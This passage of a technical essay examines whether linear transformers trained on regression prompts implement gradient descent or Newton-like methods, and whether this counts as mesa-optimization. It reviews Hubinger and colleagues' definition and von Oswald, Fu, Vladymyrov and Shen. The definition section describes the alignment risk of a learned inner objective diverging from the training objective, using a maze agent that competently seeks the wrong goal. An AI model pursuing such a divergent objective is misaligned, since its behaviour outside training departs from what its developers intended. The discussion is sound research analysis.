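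Ott solved the looped problem exactly for two dimensions and two loops. With fewer than 15 examples per prompt, the best A is a multiple of the identity (for isotropic inputs). From 15 examples on, that solution becomes a saddle and two new minimizers take over:

A = xI + kJ and its transpose

J is a quarter turn, so the term kJ gives each step a component perpendicular to the gradient. Ott found similar thresholds in numerical searches with other sizes. In six dimensions, the rotation appeared with at least 39 examples for two loops and at least 15 for four.

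An example shows how rotation can help a looped model. If S has eigenvalues 0.8 and 1.25, two separate layers can remove the error completely by using the step sizes 1/0.8 and 1/1.25. A looped model has only one step size. The best choice is about 0.976, which leaves 22 percent of the error after one step and 5 percent after two. Adding a rotation with k ≈ 0.22 removes the error completely in two steps. An error of 1 in the first direction becomes 0.22 in the first and 0.18 in the second, and the next step cancels both. Here (I − AS)² = 0, although I − AS is not zero.

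A quarter turn also has the same matrix in every rotated coordinate system, so it works whichever way the eigenvectors of S point. But the same weights must work for all prompts, not only those with these two eigenvalues, and the average gain is small. Ott's formulas imply that the rotation lowers the loss from 0.0760 to 0.0758 with 20 examples and by about 3 percent with 100. Two separate step sizes would lower the loss to 0.0525 with 20 examples.

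Gatmiry and colleagues use the same data and tied weights as Ott, and both papers find that the optimal A is near Σ⁻¹ for very long prompts. For finite prompts, Ott's exact minimizer can have a rotating part, which Gatmiry and colleagues don't mention. Their proof uses the square root of A and so treats A as symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which excludes rotation. Their theorem also applies only to very long prompts, where rotation hardly matters because k shrinks roughly like 1/√n, to about 0.001 at a million examples.

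For isotropic inputs, Ott also writes the loss differently from Gatmiry and colleagues. Ott averages the sum of squared entries of (I − AᵀS)ᴸ, while they average the trace of (I − A^(1/2)SA^(1/2))^(2L). The two expressions agree when A is a multiple of the identity. For other symmetric matrices, the second can be too small because its derivation uses the prompt's covariance where it should use the population covariance. The bound on the best symmetric A still holds, since the formula is exact at Σ⁻¹ and never overestimates the loss for other symmetric matrices. The convergence proof also holds if training starts from a multiple of the identity, because by symmetry A then stays a multiple of the identity.

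The rotation may not matter outside this setting. In Ott's preliminary checks, it disappeared once all entries of P and Q were free. Ott also compared the language models BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT shares its weights across layers, so its attention matrices should have a larger rotating part if tied weights generally favour rotation, but Ott found no significant difference.

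## Does the result show mesa-optimization in language models?

The result does not by itself show mesa-optimization in language models. Ahn and colleagues analysed small linear transformers trained only on regression problems, and whether even those models count as mesa-optimizers depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Later experiments on synthetic data give fairly good evidence that next-token prediction can produce similar algorithms. There is little evidence that pretrained language models use them, and some evidence that they don't.

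### The definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training a neural network is such a search through possible weights, and its objective is called the base objective. If the trained network itself runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

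Under this definition, whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because only its designer did any searching. Any network that implements an optimization process qualifies, even if it has no agent hidden inside it.

The safety concern is that the two objectives may lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

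Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the paper's own definition as very mechanistic.

### Does a linear transformer meet it?

In the linear transformer, the base objective is the in-context loss. The inner search, if there is one, runs over weight vectors w, and its objective is R, the least-squares loss on the prompt's examples.

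Much of the description of mesa-optimization fits this result. By Lemma 1, each layer takes a preconditioned gradient step on R. R can be computed from values the network holds, because the examples' label slots contain the residuals and R is half their mean square. In the two-layer model with d = 1, A = 0.5 and w* = 3, R falls from 11.25 to 0.70 after the first layer and to 0.04 after the second.

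But training didn't find this algorithm in the models of Theorems 2 and 3, where the weights fixed at zero build it in. Theorem 1 is better evidence that training can find it, since all the weights are free there, but it covers only a single layer.

A single layer is also a closed formula, a sum of the labels weighted by how well each example's input matches the query's. It doesn't even settle which objective the step belongs to. At w = 0, the gradient of R is the same as the gradient of

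−(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩

which rewards predictions for having the right sign and being large, without limit. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, derive linear attention from a loss of this second kind, known from Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory. The two losses separate only at the second layer, where the gradient of R has shrunk along with the residuals and the other gradient has not changed.

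With more layers, the trained network still takes a fixed number of steps, and no part of it computes R or compares one candidate w with another. A step can therefore overshoot and raise R when the inputs are much larger than in training. This doesn't settle whether the network is an optimizer, because ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size is an optimizer and has the same weakness.

A more serious objection is that the objective is hard-wired. One cannot replace squared error with absolute error and keep the rest of the circuit, as one could with a general-purpose optimizer. Without some requirement that the objective be replaceable, the word "optimizer" could apply to every program, since every program maximizes some function. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a bottle cap trivially maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. However, their definition does not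 mention replacing the objective, and the ability to do so comes in degrees. A circuit that could switch between three losses would fall between a hard-wired circuit and a general-purpose optimizer. The definition also does not require planning or power-seeking. Gradient descent on a network's weights, their standard example of an optimizer, does neither.

So a deep linear transformer is a borderline case, and I see no fact about the network that would settle it.

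The network's inner objective differs from the base objective, since fitting the examples is not the same as predicting the query, and training shrinks the step on short prompts because of this difference. But when the data change, the network overshoots, which is a failure of competence. Nothing in these models resembles the agent in the maze, which remains competent when it fails.

### From regression prompts to next-token prediction

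Language models are trained to predict the next token, not on lists of regression examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied the question in models trained to predict the next element of a sequence. Each vector in a sequence is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix stays fixed within a sequence, and a new one is drawn at random for each sequence. To predict well, a model has to infer the matrix from the sequence so far, which is again a least-squares problem. They also used versions with hidden variables and with nonlinear rules.

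A gradient step on this problem needs each vector paired with its successor, but the tokens arrive one at a time. The trained models learned to pair them. In a seven-layer softmax transformer, the first layer attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of their content, and a linear readout of its output at position 50 recovered token 49 almost perfectly.

When the researchers supplied the pairs ready-made, a single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly one gradient step, together with a good starting guess. For six-layer linear models, 16 numbers per attention head were enough to reproduce the behaviour of the original 3,200, but von Oswald and colleagues concede that the compressed formula is difficult to interpret as mesa-optimization. They therefore looked for indirect evidence. Linear readouts of deeper layers predicted the next token better, and also came closer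 to the current input multiplied by the inverse matrix that least squares requires. Full softmax transformers with three and seven layers gave similar results. Their errors fell with sequence length almost exactly as those of a hand-built algorithm did when it ran for as many steps as the transformer had layers. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers.

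This is good evidence about what the models achieve at each depth, but weaker evidence about how they achieve it. A successful readout shows that information is present, but later layers may not use it, and different algorithms can produce the same error curve.

One experiment comes closest to the worry about mismatched objectives. The researchers gave the trained models ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and labels alternate. The models had learned to pair every token with the next, so they paired each input with its label, but also each label with the unrelated input after it. A prompt with ten examples therefore contains nine spurious pairs. Error rose briefly before it fell, then settled at a higher level than proper regression would reach. Plain least squares fitted to all the pairs, including the spurious ones, shows the same pattern. The models were thus competently minimizing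 an inner objective that suited training but didn't fit this task, though the only consequence was a worse regression.

Von Oswald and colleagues call their result "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs" and say that mesa-optimization outside controlled settings needs further study.

### Building the optimizer into the layer

If transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a model with a layer that solves least squares directly should need fewer layers. The 2023 paper introduced such a "mesa-layer", and a two-layer model containing one outperformed the seven-layer transformers on the synthetic tasks. *MesaNet* scales the idea up to language models with a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens.

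In each attention head, the layer fits a linear map from keys to values (two sets of vectors computed from the tokens so far) and applies it to the current query. It solves the fitting problem with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, usually in 30 steps. With zero steps it reduces to a form of linear attention.

The natural comparison for MesaNet is with other recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory through the text and so do not look back at every earlier token. MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models and about as well as a transformer of the same size. It did better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later. The table gives percent accuracy on three groups of tests.

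| | MesaNet | Best recurrent model without a mesa-layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that depends on longer context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recalling information from the prompt | 41.8 | 40.5 | 52.3 |
| Word scrambling with 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Solving least squares inside a layer is evidently useful for language. The ten-point gap in recall suggests that softmax attention also does something least squares does not replace.

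MesaNet's solver can stop when its answer is accurate enough, which removes one objection to calling the linear transformer an optimizer. With a suitable tolerance, it matched the 30-step version using about nine steps on average, and some heads needed more steps as the text grew longer. But MesaNet is an optimizer by design, because engineers supplied the solver. Training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves", as von Oswald and colleagues put it.

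### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Even for linear regression, full transformers may learn something other than gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained the same 12-layer model as Garg and colleagues on the same task. They fitted a new readout to each layer and looked for the number of steps of a known algorithm that produced errors most similar to that layer's.

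One candidate was iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM

Substituting this into I − MS shows that each iteration squares the error. An error of 0.5 falls to about 0.000015 in four iterations, whereas gradient descent that halves the error at each step needs 15 steps to reach the same error.

From the third layer to the ninth, each transformer layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but their construction uses one layer per iteration, so it does not explain how a trained layer can match three. They conclude that the model approximates some second-order method,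 meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They do not claim that it runs Newton's method specifically, and BFGS, a related method, fitted the same pattern. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) makes a similar comparison for logistic regression, with trained transformers of 1 to 40 layers.

A harder test used inputs with variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and rotated these directions randomly for each prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, but the 12-layer transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations. A preconditioner stored in the weights doesn't help here, because the inputs vary equally in all directions when averaged over prompts. This transformer therefore cannot be running the algorithm of Theorem 3, which uses fixed preconditioners and leaves the inputs unchanged.

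GD++, the algorithm of Theorem 4, could be closer to Newton's method. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that, with suitable settings, it converges at the same rate. The reason is that each layer changes an eigenvalue λ to λ(1 − cλ)². Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 1.1, and c = 1/3. One layer reduces the difference between them from 10 percent to 0.7 percent, and another, with c rescaled to match, reduces it to about 0.004 percent. Each layer roughly squares the gap, as a step of Newton's method does, and once the eigenvalues are equal, a single gradient step solves the problem. Fu and colleagues accept this result as support for their claim. The disagreement is therefore partly about names, because GD++ takes gradient steps, but on inputs that earlier layers have transformed using the curvature.

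Vladymyrov and colleagues then made the task harder by adding label noise whose level varied from prompt to prompt. The best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty matched to the noise, but the model isn't given the noise level and has to estimate it. With d = 10 and 20 examples, GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty, and linear transformers with less restricted weights did much better. When the noise level varied uniformly up to a maximum, models with five or more layers matched or beat a tuned version of ridge regression that estimates the noise from an exact least-squares fit.

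Two extra interactions between inputs and labels help explain this. One shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their overall size, and the other makes the effective step smaller when the examples fit a linear rule poorly. The step size therefore depends on the prompt, which weakens the objection that everything about the procedure is fixed in advance.

However, the paper also proves that at every layer of a linear transformer, whatever its weights, each example's label slot holds a multiple of the original label minus ⟨w, x⟩ for some shared vector w. So finding an implicit linear model inside such a network is not evidence that training put it there.

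### Pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two easily confused claims. The weaker claim is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The stronger claim is that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Constructed weights and models trained directly on regression prompts support only the weaker claim.

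Shen and colleagues tested the stronger one on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using four text classification datasets. The model either saw one to eight examples in its prompt or received gradient updates on the same examples and then answered without them. The updates changed either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer. Shen and colleagues compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens, and found clear gaps between prompting and fine-tuning on all the measures. Accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples was between 36 and 49 percent, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach between 65 and 75 percent, roughly what prompting achieved with a few.

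This is strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal that in-context learning works like fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence on whether the model runs a small regression on its internal representations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and that a claim covering every task may be too strong to be a fair target.

Their argument from order counts more strongly against the algorithm in Ahn and colleagues' theorems. A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, and so does the linear transformer, which sums over them. LLaMA's predictions changed noticeably when the researchers reordered eight examples, and changed more than those of optimizers that process examples one at a time. This rules out the exact algorithm but not every related one, because in models that process text from left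 to right, earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so even a gradient-based procedure could depend on order.

Shen and colleagues also point out that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, far more than in LLaMA. This argument is weaker, because changing the coordinates of the hidden state would fill in most of those zeros without changing the computation.

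### Linear attention as a stand-in

One could reply that linear transformers resemble real ones closely enough for results about them to carry over. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) provides the best support for this, and shares three authors with the work on preconditioned gradient descent. Ahn, Yun and colleagues trained three-layer linear transformers on the same regression task, with d = 5, and looked for the peculiarities that make full transformers hard to train.

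Ahn et al. found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, beat stochastic gradient descent on linear transformers, as it does on language models. The random error in the gradients had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common. The loss was also more unevenly curved along the path taken by stochastic gradient descent than along Adam's. By one measure of this unevenness, the ratio between the two optimizers was 1.76 after 750 steps. Earlier work on a full transformer had found ratios from 1.65 to 3.54, depending on the layer. Making the inputs more heavy-tailed or adding layers strengthened several of these effects.

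All of these measurements concern the path the weights follow during training. Two networks can be difficult to train in the same way and still compute different things once trained, so the resemblance does not show that a language model runs gradient descent on its prompt. The resemblance in training is also uncertain, because the paper has no theory of why the effects appear and its conclusion says that linear regression may not capture the features of language data.
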